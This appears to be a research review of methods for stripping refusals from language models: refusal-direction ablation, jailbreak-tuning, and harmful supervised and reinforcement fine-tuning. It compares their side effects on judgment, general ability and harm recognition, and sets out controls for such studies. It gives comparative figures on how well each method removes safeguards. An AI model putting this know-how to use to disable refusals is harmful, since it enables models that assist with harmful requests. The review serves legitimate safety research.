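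Removing the refusal direction removes more than refusal, because the direction also picks up differences in subject matter between the harmful and harmless prompts, as Petrov found in a small Qwen model. Limiting the first-token change doesn't ensure that the damage is small. Across 56 edited models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the size of the first-token change was unrelated to how much the models lost on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming (a rank correlation of −0.03). Most lost little, but one version of Gemma 4 had a first-token change of 0.061, below the limit of 0.1, and still lost 53 points on a programming test.

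A loss of 53 points is at least easy to notice. A programming test wouldn't reveal a shift in judgment or temperament, which could do more to confound a study of harmful dispositions.

### Stock calls with nothing to refuse

Fafuła looked for shifts of this kind with a task that no model refuses, predicting whether a share price will rise or fall over the next week. The models played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in each of 18 weeks, they all read the same reports from simulated analysts and the same debate. They then had to answer "up" or "down", give a confidence between 0 and 1, and write a "confession", one sentence of evidence against their own decision.

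The comparison covered Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, each in its official release and in an ablated version from the same hobbyist publisher, huihui-ai. Each of the four models made every decision five times, for 60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Weekly price movements are close to random, and no model beat holding the market, so a consistent difference between two models reflects a difference in inclination rather than skill.

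| Ablated minus original | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" calls, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because the five answers to one question, or the calls on 60 companies in the same week, are not independent.

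Both ablated models were more optimistic than the originals. Ablated Gemma predicted "up" 12.2 percentage points more often, or about 660 more times out of 5,400. The market rose for most of the period, which can't explain the gap because the original and ablated models read the same reports. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Ablation also changed the confessions, which were 4 words longer in Gemma and 7 in Qwen and contained fewer words for risk, doubt and uncertainty in both models. In Qwen, such words fell from 3.46 per 100 words to 1.29. Concessions such as "although" and "despite" became more common. The ablated models were as consistent as the originals when given the same decision repeatedly. All four models made the same choice in all five samples in more than 90% of cases.

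Only the optimism result is a confirmed prediction. Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions: ablated models would make more "up" calls, report low confidence less often, and use fewer words of doubt in their confessions. The prediction about low confidence failed because almost no answers from any of the four models fell below the chosen threshold of 0.45. Ablated models did use fewer words of doubt, but Fafuła treats that result as exploratory because the word list, which was supposed to be fixed in advance, was drawn up afterward. The difference in average confidence was not among the predictions.

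Fafuła makes most of the opposite shifts in confidence. If ablation merely loosened the models' tongues, both should have become more confident, so the opposite signs point to collateral damage whose direction depends on the model. The intervals do rule out sampling noise. But Gemma's average confidence moved by less than one point in a hundred and Qwen's by eleven, so a fairer description might be that one model became much more confident and the other hardly changed on average. (Gemma did give a confidence of 0.60 or lower more often, in 30% of decisions instead of 16%.)

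The claim that ablation had nothing to release is also open to doubt. The original models never refused a stock call, but their activations may still have had a component along the refusal direction, as activations on harmless prompts can. In a chat model that has learned to be careful about financial advice, this direction may encode some of that caution even if the model never refuses. Removing that caution could explain the increased optimism and fewer words of doubt as well as accidental damage does.

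These ablated models differ from their originals in more than their refusals. It is less clear how far this finding extends, because it comes from one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role, and it may reflect a general cheerfulness unrelated to money. Both ablated models also came from one publisher whose exact procedure is not fully public, so we can't be sure that removing a direction was the only change.

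### The case for removing a random direction

Fafuła compared each ablated model only with its original, so deleting another direction of similar importance might also have made the models more optimistic. Formatting stayed intact and Qwen followed its instructions as well as before, which is evidence against severe damage. The agreement between the two model families is weaker evidence, because if a random edit were equally likely to raise or lower optimism, two edits would both raise it, as predicted, one time in four.

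It would help to add a control model, R, made by removing a randomly chosen direction from the original model, O, by the same method and to the same extent. R − O estimates the general effect of such an edit, and A − R estimates the effect particular to the refusal direction. If R's stock calls were as optimistic as A's, the calls would provide little evidence about refusal, and researchers could use R to estimate how much of any difference comes from the edit itself. If R matched O, the optimism would have to come from something that the refusal direction carries.

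Reblitz-Richardson used random directions as a control when testing moral judgment. The models chose between two answers in each of 48 scenarios, before and after ablation. OLMo's accuracy rose from 75% to 79% and Qwen's fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, changes no larger than removing random directions could produce. Llama's fell from 75% to 60.4%, or seven more wrong answers. Removing random directions of the same size from Llama left its accuracy at 74.7%, give or take 0.7 points, and removing random directions of twice that size left it at about 74%.

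The damage to Llama's judgment therefore comes from removing this direction in particular, and it did not depend on refusals disappearing. At half strength, ablation lowered accuracy by 8.3 points (with an interval from 2 to 17) while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal in Llama draws on a broad range of moral content, whereas in OLMo it responds mainly to a narrower signal of harm, so removing Llama's refusal direction also removes some of the moral content. Llama was the worst baseline of the three models because it kept the most refusal and its judgment lost the most accuracy. Its internal probe still scored 100%, so an unchanged probe score does not guarantee unchanged behavior.

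A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it lies almost at right angles to nearly everything the model uses, so removing it tends to do nothing. A direction that carries other known content is a stronger control. Reblitz-Richardson removed one that distinguishes text in an assistant's voice from neutral text, and Llama's judgment again stayed at 75%. This considerably strengthens the evidence that removing the refusal direction in particular affects judgment.

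Another control is to draw random directions from the part of the space where activations vary most. Reblitz-Richardson used this control on GPT-OSS, whose activations shifted along the refusal direction as its reasoning contained stronger arguments for answering a request. About one in five of the random directions showed a shift at least as large, so the shift could not be taken as evidence that the refusal direction tracked the model's decision about whether to answer.

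For studies of harmful fine-tuning, the random-direction control matters most when an ablated model scores worse than the original on ordinary questions. Suppose the ablated model gives harmful advice in 5 out of 100 answers and the original gives none. If models with random directions removed do the same, the advice is probably caused by damage to the model. If they don't, something associated with refusal was preventing the harmful advice.

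### What an ablated model reports about itself

Ablation also affects what models say about their own internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the injection strength used for this comparison, the ordinary version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none of those without. With the refusal direction removed, it reported one in 63.8% of trials with an injection and 7.3% of those without. It also named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%. Four other models showed similar changes.

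The proposed explanation is that chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this denial works partly through the same mechanism as refusal. Fine-tuning the original models to affirm that they have internal states also raised detection substantially, which supports this explanation. If that is right, removing refusal has wider effects than most people would expect, and the change in detection is one of them. Ablation also did some damage. The ablated model became incoherent under stronger injections, so the researchers had to use weaker ones for this comparison.

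When interviewed about its aims, an ablated model is likely to claim inner states more readily than the original model, even without harmful training. A fine-tuned model that admits to more than its original did may also have lost the habit of denying them. In that case, its admissions are not evidence that it learned anything new from the harmful data.

### The trouble with downloaded models

Many researchers download an ablated model instead of making one, and the download may differ from the original in ways unrelated to refusal. Fafuła found such a difference in Gemma's chat template, the small file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The ablated version came with an older template that wrapped the instructions at the start of the prompt in programming brackets and replaced their line breaks with code. The original model received the same instructions intact.

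Fafuła noticed the template mismatch because the prompts' token counts differed, threw away the run, and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the official template. The Qwen files also contained two different templates, but these produced identical text. Telling this harmless mismatch from the harmful one requires comparing the text that reaches the model, because reading the template files is not enough.

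An earlier pilot had a different flaw. It used compressed versions of the original and ablated models to save memory, but each had been compressed with different software. The pilot found that ablation removed the low end of stated confidence, which Fafuła called an "excision of doubt". With uncompressed files, the ablated Gemma reported low confidence more often than the original. The pilot models also gave inconsistent answers across five samples in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the final experiment.

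Fafuła concludes that such problems are the rule with community models. Two cases from one project can't establish that, but other cases have been reported. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that saving the edited versions of one small Qwen model dropped 15 blocks of numbers and stored 48 more at lower precision. This alone changed the model's output probabilities. The same study compared two versions of Qwen 3.8 made by different people with the same tool and default settings. One refused 26.4% of harmful requests and the other refused 40.4%.

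In the three-model design, this kind of error is easy to mistake for an effect of harmful training. If a researcher fine-tunes the official release to get F but downloads A from a hobbyist, F − A also includes any differences in template, compression or missing parts. Researchers can remove most of this risk by making both models from the same file, running them with the same template and checking that they receive identical tokens. They can also save and reload the original model through the same steps, without editing it, to see how much of the difference comes from the packaging.

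## Answer quality after ablation and after jailbreak-tuning in six models

For *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, John Halloran of Leidos made ablated and fine-tuned versions of six models and measured how often they refused and how well they answered. The ablated models mostly kept their abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal of theirs. The experiment can't show that poor answers are a sign of harmful training, because 98% of the training data was harmless and no model was trained on the harmless part alone.

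### Two altered versions of each model

Three of the originals are instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The other three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They are Qwen3-4B-Thinking and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a Llama and a Qwen model to imitate its own reasoning model, R1. (Halloran's list gives the third instruction-tuned model as plain "Qwen2.5-14B". Alibaba uses that name for the version without chat training, so this original may not have been a finished chat model.)

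Halloran made the ablated versions by permanently editing the weights, using the original team's code with slight changes. He made the others by jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful fine-tuning in which the data is mostly benign but includes a small share of harmful examples paired with jailbreak prompts (text meant to get a model past its refusals). His data had 100 harmful examples and 4,900 passages from books.

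The book passages come from a design in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens when a little harmful data gets into a harmless dataset. The first part of each passage serves as the user's message and the second as the model's answer, so the model practices continuing a text. Halloran's models trained on the whole set five times, so each processed 24,500 book passages and 500 harmful answers, counting repeats.

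### Unequal refusals

Halloran measured refusals with StrongREJECT, a set of just over 300 harmful requests with an automatic grader. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | Ablated | Jailbreak-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2 | 70.6 | 34.8 |
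| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 45.4 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 14B | 39.3 | 26.5 | 28.8 |

Ablation removed more refusals in three of the six models, and jailbreak-tuning removed more in the other three. The average refusal rates were also close, at 32% for the ablated models and 31% for the tuned ones, but the two versions of the same model sometimes differed widely. The ablated Qwen3-4B-Thinking still refused 70.6% of the requests, compared with 34.8% for the tuned version. The gap was almost as large in Qwen2.5-14B, but there the tuned version refused more.

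Ablation cut refusals by 29% on average in the reasoning models, compared with 74% in the instruction-tuned models. The procedure may suit reasoning models badly because it checks for a refusal at the start of the output, where these models write their reasoning.

The tuned models might have refused less if they had been tested with the kind of jailbreak prompt they saw in training. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) test such models this way in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. Halloran doesn't mention adding anything to the StrongREJECT requests, so his refusal rates may understate how much the training reduced refusals.

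Only DeepSeek's two models have nearly the same compliance after ablation as after jailbreak-tuning. Their ablated and tuned versions differ by 4.5 and 2.3 points, and with about 300 requests, those differences could be due to chance. The other four pairs differ by between 14 and 36 points.

### What happened to the answers

Unequal refusals matter less for most of Halloran's quality tests, because the tests contain little that a model would refuse. He used three kinds:

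- TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, in its multiple-choice form.
- TofuEval, in which a model summarizes what a city council said about a given topic and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, checks the summary against the transcript.
- Seven tests of general ability. Six cover school science, everyday reasoning and academic knowledge, and the seventh, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit.

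These are averages over the six models, calculated from Halloran's tables:

| Measure | Original | Ablated | Jailbreak-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA errors (%) | 52.8 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Unfaithful summaries (%) | 34.4 | 32.7 | 75.6 |
| Academic knowledge, MMLU (score) | 68.7 | 67.1 | 61.1 |
| Following instructions, IFEval (score) | 66.2 | 66.7 | 36.4 |
| Loss of general ability, all seven tests | – | 2.2% | 13.4% |

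The TruthfulQA error rate rose by 3.6 points after ablation and by 8.9 after jailbreak-tuning. The share of unfaithful summaries fell by 1.7 points after ablation but rose by 41.2 after jailbreak-tuning. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B got something wrong in 96.7% of its summaries.

The overall fall in unfaithful summaries after ablation comes entirely from Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate dropped from 54.7% to 43.3%. In the other five models the rate rose by 0.3 points on average, so the overall fall doesn't show that ablation makes models more accurate. The test also uses only 50 meetings, so part of Llama's improvement may be due to chance.

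Halloran writes in his introduction that the ablated models are 39.5% less likely than the jailbreak-tuned models to hallucinate, or produce false or unsupported statements. A plain average of the two error rates in his tables is 44.5% for the ablated models and 68.6% for the tuned ones, a relative reduction of 35%.

Jailbreak-tuning reduced instruction-following more than any other ability tested. Across the six models, it lowered the average instruction-following score by 45% and scores on the other six ability tests by about 9%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.9 on instruction-following at the start, 80.3 after ablation and 30.9 after jailbreak-tuning.

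Qwen3-4B-Thinking is an exception, because its ablated version lost more general ability (5.4%) than its tuned version (2.8%). Ablation did more damage than usual to this model and removed few of its refusals. The ablated version is therefore a poor baseline, since a baseline should not refuse but should otherwise match the original model.

DeepSeek's two models allow a fairer comparison because their ablated and tuned versions refuse about equally often. On TruthfulQA, the two versions have similar error rates: 64.9% ablated and 65.6% tuned for the Llama model, and 60.1% and 61.0% for the Qwen model. The tuned versions write far more unfaithful summaries, 91.3% against 22.7% for Llama and 50.7% against 26.7% for Qwen. Instruction scores also differ, by 29 and 45 points. A gap in quality therefore remains when refusal rates are about equal, but TruthfulQA doesn't show it in these models.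 Two pairs are too few to tell whether this pattern is related to refusal or to how DeepSeek trained the models.

Halloran also gave the models harmful tasks. The ablated models performed more competently than their jailbreak-tuned counterparts in 16 of 18 comparisons, although three of those leads were smaller than one point. Both exceptions involve Qwen2.5-14B. In nine of the 18 comparisons, the tuned model did worse than the original. Ablated Qwen3-4B-Thinking did better than its tuned version every time, despite refusing twice as many StrongREJECT requests, so the ablated models' advantage can't come only from refusing less. More likely, jailbreak-tuning had made the other models worse at demanding tasks of any kind.

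### Thousands of book passages

The harmful examples are only one of several possible causes of this damage. The tuned models were also trained to continue books, 49 times as often as they were trained to answer harmful requests. A model that has learned to treat a user's message as the first half of a passage will tend to continue it instead of doing what it asks. That would fit the results well, since instruction following fell much further than knowledge or reasoning. It could also explain the summaries, because a model that continues a council meeting as if it were a story will make things up.

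The learning rate is another possible cause. It sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a high rate can overwrite abilities unrelated to the new data. Halloran used ten times the rate that Bowen and colleagues used for their open models.

Bowen and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 2%, so they included models trained on book passages alone. Halloran kept the 2% mix but left out the 0% one, so his experiment can't show whether the tuned models would have become any better at summarizing meetings without the harmful examples in their training.

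The notation from the baseline design makes the gap explicit. There, t stood for everything that harmful training does apart from removing refusals. It has two parts here: b, the effect of the benign passages and of training in general, and h, the effect of the harmful examples. If the effects add up, then

F = O + r + b + h and A = O + r, so F − A = b + h

Halloran's comparison measures b and h together. A model B, trained on the benign data alone, would equal O + b and allow one to separate them:

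h = (F − A) − (B − O)

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made all four kinds of model, but with different data. Their harmful set had 51 requests with compliant answers and no book text. Their two benign sets had 50 and 1,000 examples with safe answers, some of which were refusals. They asked every model 100 harmless trivia questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1. The last row gives the average for the nine Llama and Qwen models with scores for every version.

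| Model | Original | Ablated | Harmful training | Benign, 50 examples | Benign, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Average of nine models | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As in Halloran's experiment, ablation barely lowered answer quality, while harmful training lowered it a lot. But benign training lowered it nearly as much. On average over the nine models, the harmfully trained version scored 12.7 points out of 100 below the ablated one, and the two versions with benign training scored 12.2 and 11.4 points below the original. Under the formula, the harmful content therefore accounts for about 0.5 or 1.3 points of the drop, depending on which benign version is used.

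The results vary by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Halloran also used, harmful training lowered the score by 23 points and benign training by 10 or 12, so harmful content may account for about half of the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, benign training lowered the score at least as much as harmful training. With 100 questions per model, a difference of a few points is weak evidence, and the average across models is more reliable than any single model's result.

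These figures show that fine-tuning can make answers much worse even without harmful examples. They don't apply directly to Halloran's models, because training a model to answer questions safely is different from training it to continue books. A researcher who receives two models that both comply with harmful requests, one fluent and one clumsy, could reasonably guess that the clumsy one was fine-tuned, but its clumsiness wouldn't show that the fine-tuning data were harmful.

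Jailbreak-tuning does not always reduce a model's general knowledge. Murphy and colleagues jailbreak-tuned four OpenAI models, also with 2% harmful examples, and tested their academic knowledge with MMLU. Three of the four scored about as well as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower, but it did so after every type of fine-tuning they tried. Halloran's six models, which are probably much smaller, lost 7.6 points on the same test. MMLU can miss the kind of loss that IFEval detected, so the OpenAI models may have lost some ability too.

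The damage also makes harmful intent harder to identify. A model that misreports most of the meetings it summarizes could give dangerous medical advice by mistake, and a grader who sees only the advice may count it as intentional harm. This matters when researchers ask jailbreak-tuned models ordinary questions.

### What a matched control would look like

The ideal control differs from the tuned model only in the harmful examples. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, built a pair of models on this principle to study how safety training affects answers in different languages. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no chat training, on the same 60,000 instructions, then trained one on another 20,000 ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 safety examples. An equivalent control for Halloran's experiment would be trained on 100 harmless examples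 instead of the 100 harmful ones, with everything else unchanged, including the number of passes and the learning rate.

For their main experiment, though, Yoon and colleagues used ablated models to represent models without safety training. Companies don't publish their safety data, so anyone who retrains a released model without it will probably change other parts of the training. Ablation avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the model's training in place.

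Yoon and colleagues' two methods partly agreed. On harmless questions that sounded sensitive, the researchers measured how often a judge preferred the answer of the model without safety training to that of its safety-trained counterpart. In English, the rate was 57.9% for the specially trained pair and 57.4% for an ablated model and its original. In Chinese, the rates were 41.5% and 55.6%. The ablated model was Qwen3-32B, four times the size of the models in the trained pair, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference in Chinese to the amount of Chinese safety training in the released model. An ablated model can therefore show the same overall pattern as a trained control but give a very different result on a particular measurement.

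An experimenter with a benign-only model still needs the ablated one, because the benign-only model may refuse. When Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on benign data alone, the models' harmfulness scores stayed low at every learning rate. These scores combine willingness with answer quality, so they don't show exactly how often the models still refused. If most refusals remained, comparing the tuned model with the benign-only one gives r + h, the combined effect of losing refusals and of the harmful content. The experimenter needs the ablated model to take out r and the benign-only model to take out b.

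### Refusals that come back

One remedy is to give the ablated model the same benign training as the tuned one, so that their training data differs only in the harmful answers. Another of Halloran's experiments shows why this may fail.

Halloran fine-tuned all six ablated models on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with good answers, to test whether ordinary fine-tuning could make them safer. All six then refused more often. He reports that the three instruction-tuned models recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of their refusals, and that DeepSeek's Qwen model refused more than it had before ablation. Success at one of the harmful tasks also fell. The paper gives the average reduction as 37.5% in one place and 45.3% in another, and shows the underlying scores only in charts.

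Ablation probably leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse. For instance, Reblitz-Richardson's probes still detected moral content after ablation. Further training changes the edited weights, which can then write along the removed direction again or along another with the same effect. Halloran did not examine the models' internals to check this.

General instruction data may restore refusals in an ablated model, but Cao and colleagues found that it can remove them from an intact one. An experimenter who trains both models on the same text therefore can't assume that it changes them in the same way.

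Halloran's retrained models cannot serve as the missing control for his jailbreak-tuned ones because they trained on 243,000 instructions instead of 4,900 book passages, made one pass through the data instead of five, and used a learning rate 50 times lower. Still, this much larger round of training did not drastically affect hallucinations or general ability, so training alone is not enough to explain the damage to the jailbreak-tuned models. The remaining possible causes are the book passages, the high learning rate and the harmful examples. It is also unclear whether training on book passages would restore refusals, as training on instructions did.

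If they did, retraining would remove one error but give the model the same fault as a half-ablated baseline.

Reversing the order could avoid this. The experimenter would first fine-tune the original model on the book passages alone and then ablate the refusal direction, so that no later training could bring the refusals back. This model would equal O + b + r, and subtracting it from F would leave h. The direction would have to be computed from the fine-tuned model, since training may have moved it. Even then, the ablation could be incomplete. Each model would also need more than one run. When Cao and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with the same model and data, changing only the random seed, the share of harmful requests that the models answered typically varied by 5 percentage points and once by 26.

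## Three routes to harmful compliance compared by behaviour

In Halloran's experiment, the ablated and jailbreak-tuned versions of a model often refused at very different rates, which made their other differences harder to interpret. Kabir and Tiganj came closer to comparing models that agree to harmful requests equally often. They used three methods to make compliant versions of each of two small chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All the resulting models scored near the top of the harmfulness scale, but they differed in general ability, in whether they could recognize a harmful request, and in how readily they made things up.

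### Ablation, imitation and reward

One version of each model had its refusal direction removed. A second version went through supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of harmful fine-tuning. Its training data pair each harmful request with a complete harmful answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer word for word.

The third version went through harmful reinforcement learning, which needs harmful requests but no prewritten answers. The model writes its own answers, a second model scores how fully each one complies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The technical name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Here the second model's score replaces that check.

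A supervised model may give harmful answers by reproducing the substance of those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning rules out this explanation because the model trains only on its own attempts and has no outside text to copy. It may still pick up a style that the judge rewards, and it goes through many weight updates that the ablated model does not.

Both trained versions used the same 64 training requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety test based on the risk categories in regulations and company policies. Kabir and Tiganj then measured harmfulness on two other collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, so a high score means that a model complies with requests it wasn't trained on.

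### How well matched the models are

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full harmful compliance. On AdvBench, the reinforcement-learned models averaged 4.99 (Qwen) and 4.98 (Llama), and the supervised models averaged 4.54 (Qwen) and 4.83 (Llama).

These averages are close, but a small gap near the top of a five-point scale can reflect a larger gap in behaviour. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.54 would mean that 11.5% of the answers scored 1 (5 − 4 × 0.115 = 4.54), while an average of 4.99 would mean that 0.25% did. The real scores surely include some 3s and 4s, so the supervised Qwen model could have refused at most 11.5% of the requests outright.

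An earlier experiment gives the missing detail for similar models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HarmRLVR*, applied harmful supervised fine-tuning and harmful reinforcement learning to five models, including the two that Kabir and Tiganj used. They had the same grader and the same scale, and they also reported how many answers received the top score. These are their results on AdvBench:

| Model | Average score, supervised | Average score, reinforcement | Top scores, supervised | Top scores, reinforcement |
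|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.81 | 4.95 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.91 | 4.99 | 92.3% | 99.6% |

In Qwen, a difference of 0.14 in the average comes with a difference of almost 13 points in the share of fully harmful answers, so the two kinds of trained model are only roughly matched. They are still matched much more closely than most of Halloran's pairs, and closely enough to interpret large differences on other tests.

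Answers with similar scores can also differ in tone. Liu and colleagues found that supervised models often included disclaimers or educational caveats in their harmful answers and sometimes avoided answering directly, while models trained with reinforcement learning treated harmful requests as routine questions. Despite these warnings, Kabir and Tiganj's tests of harm recognition suggest that supervised models keep less of their safety training.

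### Arithmetic, and competent harm

The original Llama model scored 76.9 on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems. The ablated version scored 77.0 and the supervised version scored 2.4. Reinforcement learning largely preserved both models' general ability.

Ablation did not lower Llama's score on this test, while one kind of harmful training removed almost all of it. But Liu and colleagues' results for their supervised models suggest that learning from harmful answers need not destroy a model's ability. They report average accuracy on three tests: GSM8K, a test of sentiment in film reviews and a test of sorting news articles by topic.

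| Model | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 |

Qwen lost almost nothing. Llama lost 13.6 points, which is a lot, but it cannot have collapsed on arithmetic as Kabir and Tiganj's model did. Its average of 67.4 over three tests is about 202 points in total, so a GSM8K score of 2.4 would have required almost perfect scores on the other two. Llama's answers to open-ended questions also scored as well after supervised training (7.79 out of 10) as before (7.73).

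Both teams trained on 64 requests from the same collection, so the amount of harmful data does not explain the difference. The content of the harmful answers or the strength of the training might explain it. The score of 2.4 would also fit a less alarming explanation, that Kabir and Tiganj's supervised Llama can still do some arithmetic but no longer works through problems step by step, or no longer states its result in a form that the test can score.

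How well the models carried out harmful requests is some help in choosing between them. Kabir and Tiganj measured what share of the compliant answers were valid, which separates agreeing to a request from helping with it competently:

| Model | Ablated | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.774 | 0.671 |

In Llama, the supervised model's compliant answers were valid about 10 percentage points less often than the ablated model's. This gap matters, but it is small for a model that had lost nearly all of its arithmetic score. Two thirds of its compliant answers were still valid, so it had not become generally incapable. Many harmful requests ask for a piece of writing or general knowledge, which a model can supply without the chain of exact steps that a word problem needs.

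In Qwen, the supervised model scored 1.9 points higher than the ablated one, a difference too small to mean much. Halloran found that ablated models nearly always handled harmful tasks more competently than tuned ones. Kabir and Tiganj's results agree with this for Llama but not for Qwen, so clumsy harmful answers are not a reliable sign of harmful training.

More than a fifth of the ablated models' compliant answers were not valid, even though these models had lost no measurable skill on GSM8K. Counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would therefore overstate how much usable help an ablated model gives them.

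### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may no longer recognize the harm, or it may recognize it and answer anyway. To tell these apart, Kabir and Tiganj asked the models to audit harmful requests instead of answering them. The models judged how clearly each request broke a policy, how strongly a safety-trained assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain harmful guidance that someone could act on.

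For each judgement, the models chose from labelled options, such as letters standing for the numbers 1 to 10. The researchers looked at the probabilities each model gave to the labels instead of reading a written reply. This gives every model a score, even a damaged one that rambles or ignores the format.

The three routes had very different effects:

- After supervised fine-tuning, harm recognition collapsed in both models.
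- After reinforcement learning, it largely survived in both.
- After ablation, it stayed near the top of the scale in Llama but dropped in Qwen.

The reinforcement-learned models therefore rated a request as a clear violation when asked to rate it, but complied when given the request itself. Cao and colleagues similarly found that, in models that had lost their refusals through harmless training, a probe of the models' internals could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the reinforcement-learned models, the distinction also appears in their own ratings.

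The reinforcement-learned model recognized harm and complied anyway, but this is not evidence that training taught it anything beyond compliance. The ablated Llama model did the same with no harmful training, just by losing its refusals. A person who knows that an act is harmful and does it anyway is usually more to blame than one who doesn't know, but the ablated model's behaviour is a good reason not to infer bad intent when a model recognizes harm and complies.

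Losing refusals had little effect on Llama's ability to recognise harm, so nearly all of the collapse in the supervised Llama model comes from something else that the training did. In Qwen, some of the decline also appeared after ablation, so comparing the supervised model only with the original would attribute too much of the decline to training on harmful answers.

The drop in the ablated Qwen model also raises the concern that the refusal direction may carry some of what a model uses to judge harm, as well as what it uses to refuse. But ablation doesn't affect model families consistently. When Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement after ablation, the result was reversed, with a Llama 3.1 model losing a good deal of accuracy and a Qwen 2.5 model losing no more than chance could explain. Those models chose between two answers in a moral scenario, though, which is a different task from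 rating a flagrantly harmful request. Experimenters have to measure harm recognition in each baseline, because they can't assume from the model family whether ablation will damage it.

The collapse after supervised training may also be partly a failure to do the rating task. A model that can no longer use the labels might spread its probability evenly over all ten, and the resulting average of 5.5 would look like a moderate rating without reflecting any judgment of the request. This is a serious possibility for the supervised Llama, given its arithmetic score. Having the model rate obviously harmless requests on the same scale would help settle this, since a model that still recognizes harm should rate them lower. Giving it unrelated questions with the same kind of labels would also help. The harmless requests would test the high scores too, because a model that calls everything a violation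 would score well on a set of only harmful requests.

### A prompt to think about safety first

If a model still recognizes harm but doesn't act on it, a reminder might restore some refusals. Kabir and Tiganj tested this on AdvBench by adding a safety-reflection prompt and changing nothing else. The prompt told the model to consider whether the request was dangerous, whether a safe assistant would refuse it and whether an answer could help someone do harm, and then to give only its final answer.

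The reminder greatly reduced the average harmfulness scores of the reinforcement-learned models, from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, about 87% of Qwen's answers and 61% of Llama's would have become harmless. The reminder also affected the ablated models, moderately in Qwen and more strongly in Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj call the response of the supervised models negligible. That is fair for Qwen, whose score went from 4.54 to 4.29. For Llama, the reported figures conflict. In one pair the score goes from 4.83 to 4.78, a negligible change, but in another it falls from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly below the 2.7 of the Llama trained with reinforcement learning. If the second pair is right, the supervised Llama responded to the reminder at least as well as the reinforcement-learning one, which is supposed to be unusually responsive.

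The interpretation depends on which figure for the supervised Llama is correct. The other models' results fit a simple account in which a model responds to the reminder to the extent that it still recognizes harm. Both reinforcement-learned models recognized harm and responded strongly. The ablated Llama recognized harm better than the ablated Qwen and responded more. The supervised Qwen neither recognized harm nor responded. The supervised Llama would also fit this account if it stayed at 4.78. If it fell to 2.5 even though its harm recognition had collapsed, it would contradict the account, and there would be no general rule that supervised training makes a model unresponsive to safety reminders.

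Even a fall to 2.5 would not prove that the model had reflected. The score measures how harmful the answer is, and a badly damaged model might respond to a longer, more complicated prompt with something irrelevant, which would also score low. The prompt's wording may also explain the fall in the other models. It mentions twice that the request may be unsafe and twice that a safe assistant might refuse, which may make a model more likely to refuse any request. Using the same prompt with harmless requests would show whether the models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or had become cautious about everything.

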